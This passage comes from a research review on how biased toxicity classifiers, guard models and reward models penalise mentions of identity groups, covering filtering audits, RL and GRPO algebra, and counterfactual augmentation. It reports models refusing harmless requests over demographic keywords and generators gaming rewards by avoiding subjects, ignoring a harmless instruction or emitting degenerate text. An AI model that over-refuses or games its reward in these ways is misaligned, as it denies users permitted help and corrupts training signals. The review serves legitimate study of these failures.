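| Quality filter modelled on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% |

At a conventional threshold, Perspective removed about one mention in a thousand, with almost no difference between men and women. This is much milder filtering than discarding 78% of C4. Two of the other classifiers removed mentions of women three to four times as often as mentions of men, though both rates were low. Much of this gap could come from differences in occupation, because pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whom the filters removed. Quality filters, which keep documents that resemble a trusted source, removed far more text and affected men more than women.

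A newer audit found larger gaps. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four training filters and three guard models on web sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Four of the seven systems flagged mentions of transgender people significantly more often than mentions of cisgender people:

| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
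|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

These rates are so high because the comparison used only sentences that at least one training filter had already flagged, so they are a poor guide to how often the systems flag ordinary web text. The four systems are a word list and three guard models, and don't include the two learned toxicity classifiers among the training filters. The word list's gap in the first row means that either the sentences about transgender people contained more sexual vocabulary or the list includes words for transgender people. If the sentences did contain more sexual vocabulary, that difference partly explains the guard models' gaps.

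Two linguistics students judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guards flagged. The researchers had chosen many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so these percentages aren't estimates of the false positive rate across the web.

Neither audit trained a generator. Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing the whole chain with *SLAyiNG*, a dataset of 3,405 harmless examples of queer slang. The Dolma classifier flagged 7.8% of them as toxic. The researchers then checked whether a model with about a billion parameters, trained on Dolma, was worse at predicting the slang terms that the classifier scored as more toxic, and found no significant correlation. The model was, however, worse at predicting terms that Dolma's quality filter scored lower, and the researchers suggest that quality filters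 may be the real reason queer slang is missing from training data.

This result is a reason not to assume that every biased toxicity filter damages the generator. But it is only a correlation, and informal writing may be both low in "quality" and hard to predict, regardless of what the filter removed. The result also concerns slang, which a classifier can misjudge without any shortcut for words like "gay".

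The older experiments therefore apply only partly to modern models. The bound and the selection effect hold whatever the generator's size or age, but the measured damage varies with the setting, so results from GPT-2 or from a threshold of 0.05 shouldn't serve as estimates for a modern model filtered at 0.8. None of these newer studies trained the same generator on data from a biased filter and from a corrected one, so the size of the effect today is unknown.

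### Blocked outputs in current systems

Outsiders can see a refusal but usually can't tell what caused it. In 2018, Microsoft's chatbot Zo could discuss Christianity but not Islam, according to a news report that Xu and colleagues cite. The failure could have come from a separate filter, a word list or the chatbot's own training.

Recent tests of image generators have the same problem. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sent four generators 1,831 prompts that each described a scene without naming the stereotyped attribute. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of the requests, mostly in the categories of race, religion and profession, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. A prompt can leave out the stereotype and still name a group, so an identity-term shortcut could explain some of the missing images, but the researchers didn't test for one.

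Other results don't fit a general pattern of blocking identity terms. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) reports that Google's Imagen 3 produced images for every prompt. Almost all the prompts DALL-E 3 refused were about politics, and it refused more often for non-Western countries. GPT-Image refused no more than 20% of prompts in any category, with no major skews. In *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), a study with queer artists, the words most associated with rejected DALL-E 3 prompts included terms for sex, bodies, violence and criticism of the police.

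For text, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that demographic keywords alone can trigger refusals of harmless prompts. This closely resembles the shortcut, but the audit examined the models' own refusals, which may come from training rather than from a classifier that screens the output. The false positives found in audits of moderation services and guard models are more direct evidence that a separate classifier would block harmless text, because an operator who uses such a system as an output filter will block whatever it wrongly flags.

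### Whether filters protect the same groups

One defence of these filters is that the groups who lose harmless text are often the ones who face the most abuse. A generator that insults Muslims is worse for Muslims than one that occasionally refuses a question about Islam. There is some evidence of a benefit. When Welbl and colleagues prompted their models with tweets in African American English, human raters' average toxicity score for the continuations fell from 0.11 with the standard model to 0.02 with the most heavily filtered one. For White-Aligned English, it fell from 0.10 to 0.04. With 100 outputs per condition, the standard errors are large enough that even the larger drop is only suggestive, and the comparison concerns dialect rather than the naming of a group.

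Refusals of harmful requests also appear protective. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, filled 800 abusive request templates with the names of 41 groups and sent the requests to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Among religious groups, all three models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims. Gemini did so whether its adjustable safety filter was on or off.

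But a shortcut would produce the same pattern. If the word "Muslim" raises the chance of refusal in every request, the model will refuse more abuse of Muslims and also more harmless questions about them. Only matched harmless requests can show whether the model is relying on this shortcut. Protection that depends on familiar identity terms also leaves some groups less protected. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found that models often protected prominent racial and religious groups better than disabled people.

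Catching abuse is a reason to have a filter, but it does not justify flagging harmless text. A developer who has only a flawed classifier must still choose between using it and having no filter. Using it is easier to justify for finished outputs, where a missed insult reaches a user directly and the operator can replace a bad filter quickly.

Removing toxic text from training data may not be the best protection against toxic outputs. The strictest filter in Welbl and colleagues' experiment made the generator's internal representations slightly less useful for detecting toxicity (the F1 score fell from 0.78 to 0.73). In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. More 4chan text made the models more toxic before steering, but it also gave them a clearer internal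 representation of toxicity. After steering based on that representation, models trained with some 4chan text were less toxic than those trained on C4 alone. A developer could therefore keep more text about attacked groups and control abuse later. However, the steering relies on examples that people labelled as toxic, so if those labels associate "gay" with abuse, the shortcut could return at that stage.

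## What happens when the classifier supplies the reward

A filter chooses among existing texts, while reinforcement learning changes the generator so that it writes more of whatever scores well. Reinforcement learning also responds to score differences between texts on the same side of a filter's threshold, which the filter would treat alike. A classifier with an identity-term shortcut could therefore do more damage as a reward than as a filter.

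Simple algebra shows how large the effect could be, but it is much less certain whether the effect has occurred in practice, because researchers have rarely looked for it.

### How a small deduction becomes a large change

For one prompt, let p(y) be the starting model's probability of writing response y, s(y) the trained model's probability, and r(y) the reward. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages ln(s(y)/p(y)) over the responses that the trained model writes. Training then tries to maximise

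Σ s(y) r(y) − β Σ s(y) ln(s(y)/p(y))

where β is the price of drifting. The best possible model is

q(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

β ln Z − β Σ s(y) ln(s(y)/q(y))

The first term doesn't depend on the trained model. The sum in the second term is the trained model's drift from q, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. So no model can do better than q.

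The earlier formula for filtered output has the same form, but with the filter's probability of accepting a text in place of exp(r(y)/β). That probability is the same for every text well below the threshold, while the exponential changes with any difference in score.

Suppose the classifier deducts 0.2 whenever a response mentions a certain group, and mentions make no other difference to the reward. The odds of a mention are then multiplied by exp(−0.2/β). With β = 0.1, that is exp(−2), or 0.135. If the starting model mentions the group in 10% of its responses, the odds fall from 0.111 to 0.015, and the rate falls to about 1.5%. The result depends heavily on β:

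| β | Odds multiplied by | Mention rate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.819 | 8.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.368 | 3.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.135 | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.2% |

The two sentences that Perspective scored so differently would earn rewards of 0.68 ("Black woman") and 0.97 ("French man"). By the same calculation, with β = 0.1, training multiplies the probability of the second sentence relative to the first by about 18.

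The drift penalty gives a group little protection, because a model can drop a subject with little drift. If a group appears in 10% of responses, and the model stops mentioning it but otherwise keeps its responses in the same proportions, the drift is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. The drift is smaller for groups mentioned less often, at about 0.01 for a group that appears in 1% of responses.

A perfect toxicity classifier would also reduce mentions of the group somewhat if the generator sometimes insults it. For example, 100 of 1,000 responses might mention the group, 20 of them abusively, and 18 of the other 900 might also be abusive. A reward that removed all the abusive responses and nothing else would leave 80 that mention the group and 882 that don't, so the mention rate would fall from 10% to 8.3%. A small fall in mentions is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, but a fall to 1.5% would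 mean that most of the harmless mentions had gone too.

Training usually stops before it reaches the optimum, and the amount a real classifier deducts varies with the rest of the sentence. So the formula shows which way training pushes and how far it could go, but it doesn't predict the result of any particular run.

### What GRPO cancels and what it keeps

Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The generator writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm standardises their rewards:

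advantage of response i = (reward of response i − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. "Group" here means the set of responses to one prompt, not a group of people.

Demir, Shen and colleagues point out in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) that this standardisation removes any shift that applies equally to all responses to a prompt. If a reward model takes 0.3 off the reward for every response because the prompt names Muslims, the mean falls by 0.3 too, and the advantages stay the same. The exponential formula has the same property, because a constant added to every reward also changes Z and cancels out.

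A penalty on mentions in the response does not cancel, because some responses to the prompt contain a mention and others don't. The table shows four responses, the first two without a mention and the last two with one:

| Case | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good responses, mentions cost 0.2 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| The same, with 0.3 off every response | 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
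| Equally good responses, mentions cost 0.02 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.88, 0.88 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Two good and two poor responses, mentions cost 0.02 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.88, 0.48 | +1.05, −0.95, +0.95, −1.05 |

The penalty in the third case is a tenth as large as in the first but produces the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences, so a tiny penalty matters most when the responses are otherwise equally good. In the last case the responses differ in quality, and the same penalty has little influence. This may make shortcuts more important late in training, when the generator rarely writes a bad response.

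If every response mentions the group, or none does, a fixed penalty has no effect. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a general form of this problem in safety training, where a harmful request could produce eight refusals that all earned a reward of 1. Identical rewards give advantages of zero, so that prompt only trains the generator to stay close to the starting model. GRPO made no progress with 30 prompts and began to work only after the researchers enlarged the set to 1,000.

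The penalty therefore acts mainly where naming the group is optional. Every answer to "What do Muslims celebrate at Eid?" will probably mention Muslims, so a fixed deduction lowers all the scores equally and cancels out when the answers are compared. But if the request is for a story about a family's weekend, and a shortcut lowers the score of the one story out of the four that features a Muslim family, training makes such stories less likely. Tests that ask a generator about a named group could miss this change completely.

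### Experiments that used a classifier as the reward

Few researchers have trained a generator on a toxicity classifier's scores and then examined how it writes about groups. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) came closest in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*. Xu and colleagues had found that other detoxification methods harmed text about minorities, and Faal, Schmitt and Yu wanted to avoid this. They trained a BERT classifier on Civil Comments to predict toxicity and, as separate tasks, the kind of toxicity and the gender, religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation mentioned. They hoped these extra tasks would reduce identity bias. They then used the classifier's toxicity output as the reward for the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters.

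The training reduced toxicity as measured by Perspective. When the model continued each harmless opening 20 times, the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation fell from 23.4% before training to 0.5% after. Faal and colleagues also used openings from Wikipedia about particular groups. For openings about religion, the share fell from 45.3% to 2.0%.

The writing also changed most for religious openings. The perplexity of their continuations rose by about a third, from 71 to 95, compared with 9% for openings about women and 4% for those about men. It fell slightly for all four ethnic groups tested. Faal and colleagues conclude that the text generated for religious openings no longer resembled existing writing. The generator might have learned to avoid religious vocabulary, or it might have lost fluency on the subject for some other reason.

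The experiment can't settle the matter, because Faal and colleagues did not count identity mentions, and their openings had already introduced the group or person. They also never trained a second generator with an ordinary toxicity classifier as the reward. When they compared the two classifiers on toxicity detection, the extra tasks raised the F1 score from 0.77 to 0.89, but an overall F1 score doesn't show whether the shortcut was gone. Perspective graded the generator's outputs, and the reward classifier had learned from data labelled under Perspective's guidelines, so the two may share some mistakes. The generator could then appear less toxic by avoiding words that both penalise.

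Another test by Faal and colleagues shows how readily training can lead a generator to score well with useless text. When they removed the drift penalty, the generator began to repeat fragments such as "prec prec prec". These contain nothing toxic, so the reward did not discourage them. The drift penalty prevented this collapse, but it would have done much less to preserve mentions of a group. They adjusted β to aim for a drift of 18, and dropping a subject that appears in 10% of responses requires a drift of only 0.105.

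In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) used a classifier for social bias instead of toxicity. They had three language models compare sentences from existing tests of stereotyping, then trained a small RoBERTa model to predict the resulting scores. They used the RoBERTa model as the reward when training Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, with GRPO and four responses per prompt. About half of the prompts came from Civil Comments.

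Average toxicity on openings about religion fell from 0.070 to 0.030. The trained model also said more often that a question lacked enough information when only a stereotype supported an answer, and its accuracy on such questions rose from 27.5% to 31.2%. These are real improvements, but Reddy and colleagues didn't measure how often the model mentioned groups either.

Two of the three samples that Reddy and colleagues published show the model avoiding the subject. After an opening about a "jihadist" in the White House, it wrote about a friend who had served in the US Army. When asked to fill a gap with "he" or "she", it wrote "the activist". Reddy and colleagues consider both responses desirable. Changing the subject is a reasonable response to the first prompt, but the second response is harder to defend because the model ignored a harmless instruction. A sentence that names no group is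 unlikely to stereotype one, so avoidance is a reliable way to score well when the reward measures only bias. Three hand-picked samples can't show how common this avoidance became.

As with filters, a direct test would compare a generator trained with the faulty classifier to one trained with a corrected version. Here, researchers would count harmless mentions of identity groups in responses to prompts that name no group. Neither experiment made this comparison, so the predicted fall in mentions remains untested.

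### Identity terms in preference reward models

Most developers use a reward model trained on people's preferences rather than a toxicity classifier alone. Several studies have found that identity affects these models' scores. The findings are only indirect evidence about toxicity classifiers, because a preference model's score covers much more than toxicity, and identity can raise it as well as lower it.

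The finding closest to the shortcut comes from Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. They also searched for longer answers with extreme scores. They report that the models systematically gave low scores to references to groups, including "homosexuals", "Black people" and "Jews", and suggest that training for harmlessness may have caused this.

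This kind of penalty would not cancel in GRPO, because the question stays the same and only the answer varies. But the question is strange, so a low score may only mean that the answer makes no sense. In the results for a two-billion-parameter model, "LOVE" scored 4.56, while "blacks" scored −9.25, close to "killers" and "massacres". "Pathologist" also scored −9.25, and bias against pathologists is an unlikely explanation. The test would be more convincing with natural sentences in which mentioning the group makes sense.

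In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on public preference data. They then showed each model two copies of the same response, each beginning with a different short prefix, such as "I am a woman." An unbiased model should prefer each prefix half the time.

One model, based on Llama 2 7B, was trained on data from a Reddit legal advice forum, with upvotes serving as preferences. It preferred "I am a woman." to "I am a man." in 90% of comparisons, and "I am black." to "I am white." in 79%. All seven model architectures trained on this data had large gender and racial preferences.

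The identity statements raised the score here. The same model preferred the prefix "I am a woman." to no prefix in 99% of comparisons, and "I am white." in 91%. Forum users may upvote people who explain their own situation, so the model might reward almost any personal statement. That could explain the preference over no prefix, but not the preference for one gender over the other, because the statements for each gender have the same form.

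The prefixes could also outweigh the quality of the advice. The reward model normally agreed with the forum's preferences 79% of the time. When Kumar and colleagues added "I am a woman." to only the worse answer, agreement fell by 18 percentage points. It fell by 15 points with "I am black." and by 5 points with "I am white." The model's preference for these prefixes concerns the response, so GRPO would keep it, and a generator might learn to claim an identity it doesn't have. However, Kumar and colleagues tested only reward models and did not train a generator on the scores. They also found that data augmentation reduced the reward models' bias.

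Reward models can also favour particular claims about a group. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models on two collections of questions about stereotypes. One question describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Some models tended to score the stereotyped answer highest, while others gave the highest score to the answer that declined to choose. Because the biases were inconsistent, the stereotypes a generator learned could depend on which reward model its developer picked.

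Two reward models that rank responses the same way can produce different generators, contrary to what Elle argues, because the exponential formula depends on the size of a reward difference as well as its direction. With β = 0.1, a deduction of 0.2 multiplies the odds by 0.135 and one of 0.4 multiplies them by 0.018, though both put the responses in the same order.

Some gaps in reward scores do not affect GRPO. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) benchmarked the "group fairness" of eight reward models, using 2,000 research abstracts from each of eight academic fields. Every model's average scores differed significantly across fields, with differences between at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields.

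But this result is weak evidence about identity. The groups were physicists, economists and other specialists, and the texts named no group. The benchmark also depends on the abstracts being equally good in every field. More importantly, each abstract answered a different prompt, a request for an abstract to fit a particular title. If a reward model gives every economics response 0.5 less than every physics response, GRPO removes the difference. Only a preference among responses to the same economics prompt would affect training.

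### From the reward model to the generator

An October 2026 study by Demir and colleagues provides the best evidence that a reward model's sensitivity to identity can spread to a generator. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a person was black or white, or female or male. They selected 1,737 pairs for which this difference should not affect the answer, such as requests for cooking instructions.

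They first examined an open reward model from the company Skywork. A small language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the reward model scored each response twice, once under each version of the prompt. Demir and colleagues used only responses that contained none of the racial or gender terms in their swapping rules, so the text was exactly the same both times. The table shows how much higher the score was under the white or male prompt:

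| | All responses | Written for the white or male prompt | Written for the black or female prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.243 | 0.331 | 0.153 |
| Gender | 0.236 | 0.379 | 0.088 |

These gaps combine two effects. The reward model favors white and male prompts by a constant amount of about 0.24, whatever the response, and it gives each response a bonus under the prompt it was written for. This bonus widens the gap for responses written for the white or male prompt and narrows it for the others, so it equals half the difference between the last two columns, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. The numbers are on the reward model's own scale and aren't comparable with toxicity scores.

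GRPO cancels the constant preference for white and male prompts because the preference shifts the scores of all responses to a given prompt equally. It could still do harm in other methods. For example, if a developer pooled responses to many prompts and kept those above a fixed score for further training, they would keep more responses to white and male prompts.

The own-prompt bonus does affect GRPO. The reward model scores content higher when it is tailored to the person in the prompt, even when the tailoring serves no purpose. Among responses to the same prompt, the more tailored ones get higher advantages. For example, if the reward model scores a warm tone higher for women and a plain list of steps higher for men, the generator learns to answer the same question differently for women and men.

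Demir and colleagues then tested whether this happens. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 10,000 conversations that mentioned no people, so that it would start with little bias. Next, they trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps on Skywork's rewards, with a very weak drift penalty (β = 0.001). The answers became more helpful according to the reward model, but the differences between groups grew.

During training, the gap between groups grew on a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, about people who differ only in race or gender. Accuracy also fell on questions where the right answer was to treat two groups equally. In open-ended answers, the trained generator more often changed its advice or tone to suit the person's group, or commented on the group without being asked, according to three language models used as graders. The graders agreed only modestly beyond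 chance, but the other two tests didn't depend on them.

Demir and colleagues also linked these changes to the reward. They took the answers written for one group, swapped the racial or gender words, and compared the edited answers' scores with those of answers written for the other group. Before training, the scores were nearly the same. After GRPO, the reward model gave clearly higher scores to the answers written for the group in the prompt. Objectives that compared the two versions of a prompt slowed the growth of bias but didn't prevent it.

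The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a popular multiple-choice test, didn't detect the problem. The generator did better on it after ordinary GRPO than before. Reddy and colleagues also reported an improvement on BBQ, so their result doesn't rule out new differences in how their model wrote about groups.

The study shows a generator learning from a reward model whose scores depend on identity, but the generator learned to comment on identity more, whereas a toxicity shortcut that penalizes mentions should teach it to do so less. The study also had no comparison run with a reward model whose scores did not depend on identity, so some of the growth in bias could come from longer and more elaborate answers, which have more room for differences. The experiment covered only one small generator, one reward model and two comparisons between groups.

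Other evidence shows that a generator doesn't always adopt its reward model's preferences. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) examined the reward model behind Starling, an open chatbot. The researchers inserted the names of 181 countries into answers to 554 Reddit questions, such as which country has the best flag. The reward model's ranking of countries closely matched Americans' opinions in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93 across the countries in both lists. The chatbot trained on those rewards ranked the countries quite differently, and its ranking stayed close to that of the model it had started from.

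The researchers suggest that questions of this kind seldom appeared in training. If so, the chatbot rarely wrote competing answers that named different countries, and the reward model's preferences among countries had little chance to affect its training. A shortcut for "Muslim" could likewise be harmless when a developer trains a model on mathematics but damaging when the training covers stories or general conversation. An audit of the reward model alone can't distinguish these cases, because the effect also depends on the training prompts.

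Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, studied reward models designed to measure image quality. They found that training image generators on these models' scores reduced the demographic diversity of the people shown, reinforced stereotypes and disproportionately sexualised women. This makes it more plausible that rewards could also reduce mentions of identity groups in text, but the study involved different models, and the generated images contained no identity terms.

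### Refusals that depend on the group named

Users can see some group differences directly when a chatbot refuses a request about one group but accepts the same request about another. In one case from Khorramrouz and Levy, a model declined to produce stereotypes about Mexican people but listed some about French people. Such chatbots may have inherited a classifier's shortcut through their rewards, but the differences alone don't establish this.

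Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, measured these differences for jokes. They wrote 80 requests for a joke told by a member of one group about a member of another, some friendly and some malicious, and then swapped the speaker and the target. The tests covered 33 identities and five models. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model refused when the first person in the pair told the joke:

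| Speaker and target | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy person about a poor person | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| White person about a Black person | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Straight person about a gay person | 45.0 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| Software engineer about a janitor | 33.8 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 35.0 | 2.5 |

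An identity-term shortcut is a poor explanation for these gaps. Both versions of each request contain the same two identity terms, so a classifier that reacted only to the presence of "Black" or "gay" would treat the versions alike. The models must have distinguished the speaker from the target. The largest gap is for wealth, and the gap for janitors is also substantial. Neither is among the identities that people labelled in Civil Comments, and abuse of janitors is probably too rare there for a classifier to learn much from it.

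Kim and colleagues note that the refusals follow a common social rule that jokes about people with less power are less acceptable than jokes about people with more. Some of the differences may therefore reflect a judgement about harm that many people would share. It is harder to justify a model answering a friendly request differently, or accepting a joke more readily because the speaker is blind.

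A refusal that clearly depends on one word is not proof of a faulty toxicity classifier. Even if no separate filter was involved, the chatbot could have learned to refuse from ordinary web text, example refusals written by the developer's staff, or human preferences. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* points to audits of safety training data, which found that the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness can produce different behaviour towards different groups.

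Favourable treatment of a group raises the same problem. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested six models on three tasks and found 22 gender biases, all favouring women, and 21 racial or ethnic biases, all favouring minorities. Training on human or AI feedback may have overcorrected for discrimination, but the researchers say they have no direct evidence of this. They propose comparing a base model with its trained counterpart while keeping the rest of the training data the same. Tracing a bias to a toxicity classifier would also require changing the classifier and repeating the training.

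## Training on counterfactual pairs as a remedy

A counterfactual pair consists of two texts that differ in one chosen respect, such as the group they name. Counterfactual augmentation adds such pairs to the training data so that a classifier stops relying on the wrong feature. Researchers use the term for procedures with quite different effects. The most effective ones nearly eliminate score differences between the groups on a developer's list but do much less for groups that aren't on it, and one procedure often increases false positives.

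### Three procedures that share a name

The simplest procedure adds harmless text about a group and doesn't need pairs. In the worked example of 100,000 comments, the identity term occurs in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.2% of benign ones. Adding about 2,600 benign comments that contain the term raises the benign rate to 3%. The term then occurs in 3,080 comments, of which 300, or 9.7%, are toxic. This is the same toxic share as in the whole collection, so the term alone no longer helps to predict toxicity. A classifier that flagged every comment with the term would still catch the 300 toxic comments, but its false positives would rise from 180 to 2,780.

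Another procedure adds a copy of each comment with the identity term swapped and the label unchanged, whether benign or toxic. For example, the benign comment "Some people are gay" yields "Some people are straight", also labelled benign. Suppose the term in the example is swapped with another group's name, which occurs in 1,000 comments, 50 of them toxic. Once every comment has a swapped copy, each name occurs in 1,480 comments, 350 of them toxic. Treating the two groups differently then no longer improves the classifier's fit to the training data. But treating both names as signs of abuse still does, because about 24% of the comments with either name are toxic, compared with about 10% of all comments.

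The remaining procedure makes the smallest edit that changes a text's correct label. Its effect depends on which words the editor changes. Changing "I hate women" to "I admire women" discourages the shortcut, because "women" appears under both labels and only the verb differs. Changing it to "I hate oranges" also produces a correctly labeled pair, but the only difference is that "women" has been replaced, so a classifier that sees many such pairs may learn that naming the group is enough to make a text hateful.

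### Adding harmless text about a group

Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to their 127,820 training comments. For each identity term over-represented in toxic comments, they added enough passages to bring the toxic share of texts containing it down to the average. They did this separately for texts of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier was sensitive to length. Based on its frequency in the data, "gay" alone would have needed roughly 3,000 passages. The researchers assumed that encyclopaedia text was harmless, so they didn't need to have the passages labelled. When they checked 1,000 texts, 99.5% were harmless.

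As a control, they trained another version with 4,620 randomly chosen passages. The equality differences in the table add up the gaps between each term's error rate and the overall rate on template sentences:

| Added passages | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference | AUC on ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.960 |
| Random | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.957 |
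| With identity terms | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.959 |

The random passages didn't help, so the improvement came from the identity terms, not the extra text. Overall accuracy barely dropped, but the false positive difference fell by only 29%. That difference is summed over about 50 terms, each of which can add at most 1, so the reported totals presumably cover all ten training runs. If so, the average gap between a term's false positive rate and the overall rate fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10.

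Article text also differs from comments, so a classifier could learn that "gay" is harmless in encyclopaedic prose without changing how it scores conversation. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since the templates include conversational sentences such as "I am a gay person, ask me anything". Still, the method helps only the groups a developer chooses. When Jigsaw used it on Perspective, it added no examples for Black and Asian people, and results for those groups didn't improve.

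### Masking, swapping and logit pairing

Garg and colleagues compared three ways of making a classifier treat identity terms alike. Masking replaces every listed term with the same placeholder. Swapping adds copies of comments with a different identity term and the original label. Logit pairing also makes a swapped copy of each comment, but adds a penalty to the training loss when the two versions score differently:

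loss = ordinary loss + λ × |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here x′ is the swapped copy of comment x, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and g is the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), of the toxicity score p. Scores of 0.98 and 0.02 have logits of about 3.9 and −3.9, so that pair would add about 7.8λ to the loss. The penalty acts directly on the difference in logits, whereas training on swapped copies only gives the classifier more labeled examples from which it might learn to ignore the term.

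The researchers used 35 identity terms in training and kept 12 others out. The table gives the average change in score when one term replaces another in short harmless comments, followed by the scores of two sentences:

| Method | Gap, 35 listed terms | Gap, terms kept out | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
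| Masking | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | – | – |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Training on copies with swapped identity terms reduced the gap for listed terms by only 9%, and on harmless template sentences the gap rose from 0.180 to 0.226. Logit pairing almost eliminated the gap for listed terms, but even its strongest setting reduced the gap for unlisted terms by only about a sixth.

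Logit pairing also lowered the penalty that all groups shared. Identity terms on their own scored 0.12 on average after the strongest version of this training, while the placeholder in the masked model scored 0.54. The formula doesn't guarantee lower scores, because two equal scores of 0.61 would also satisfy it.

Every method had an AUC between 0.962 and 0.964 on the general test set, but the strongest logit pairing caught fewer of the toxic test comments with identity terms. It missed 83 that the normal classifier had caught, and caught only 20 that the normal one had missed. One of the researchers judged that in 27 of the 83 cases, naming a different group would have changed the correct label. A classifier that ignores which group a comment names will tend to miss such cases. The other 56 may have been missed because identity terms now contributed less to the score.

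### Edits that change the label

Minimal edits are supposed to teach a classifier what makes a text hateful. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested whether they also reduce false positives on texts with identity terms. They trained BERT either on original posts only or on a mixture of original and edited posts. They then tested it on tweets containing gendered words or identity terms, and on HateCheck:

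| Task and test set | False positives, original data | False positives, with edits | Misses, original data | Misses, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, tweets | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Hate speech, tweets | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |

False positives rose in three of the four tests, and the sexism data may show why. Crowdworkers made all of its edited posts by turning sexist posts into non-sexist ones, and one way to do that is to replace the gendered word. The hostile words then appear under both labels, while the gendered word appears mainly under "sexist", as in the pair about women and oranges. When Sen and colleagues trained classifiers on one kind of edit at a time, those trained on changes to identity words had the highest false positive rates on HateCheck. Mixing in other edits,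 such as added negations, reduced false positives for hate speech without lowering the F1 score.

The exception in the last row supports the same explanation. In the hate speech data, 55% of the edits changed emotional words, so presumably many pairs kept the same group and changed the attitude towards it. BERT trained on these edits stopped flagging sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims".

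These results show that training on counterfactual edits can make a classifier more accurate overall while it flags more harmless text about groups. They don't prove that the edits strengthened the shortcut. In the first three rows, the classifiers trained with edits flagged more hateful texts as well as more harmless ones, and in two of those rows misses fell by more than false positives rose. A higher threshold might have removed some of the added false positives. The comparison also leaves out texts without identity terms, where false positives may have risen too.

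Writing such edits by hand is expensive, and software can change the wrong part of a text. Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, reduced these mistakes by repeating the process, each time using the edited data to train a better model for choosing which words to edit. Their analysis implies that repetition increases the mistakes if the first model is wrong too often. They tested the method on texts such as beer and hotel reviews, where people agree more about which words determine the label than they do for hate speech.

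### Removing the words a classifier relies on

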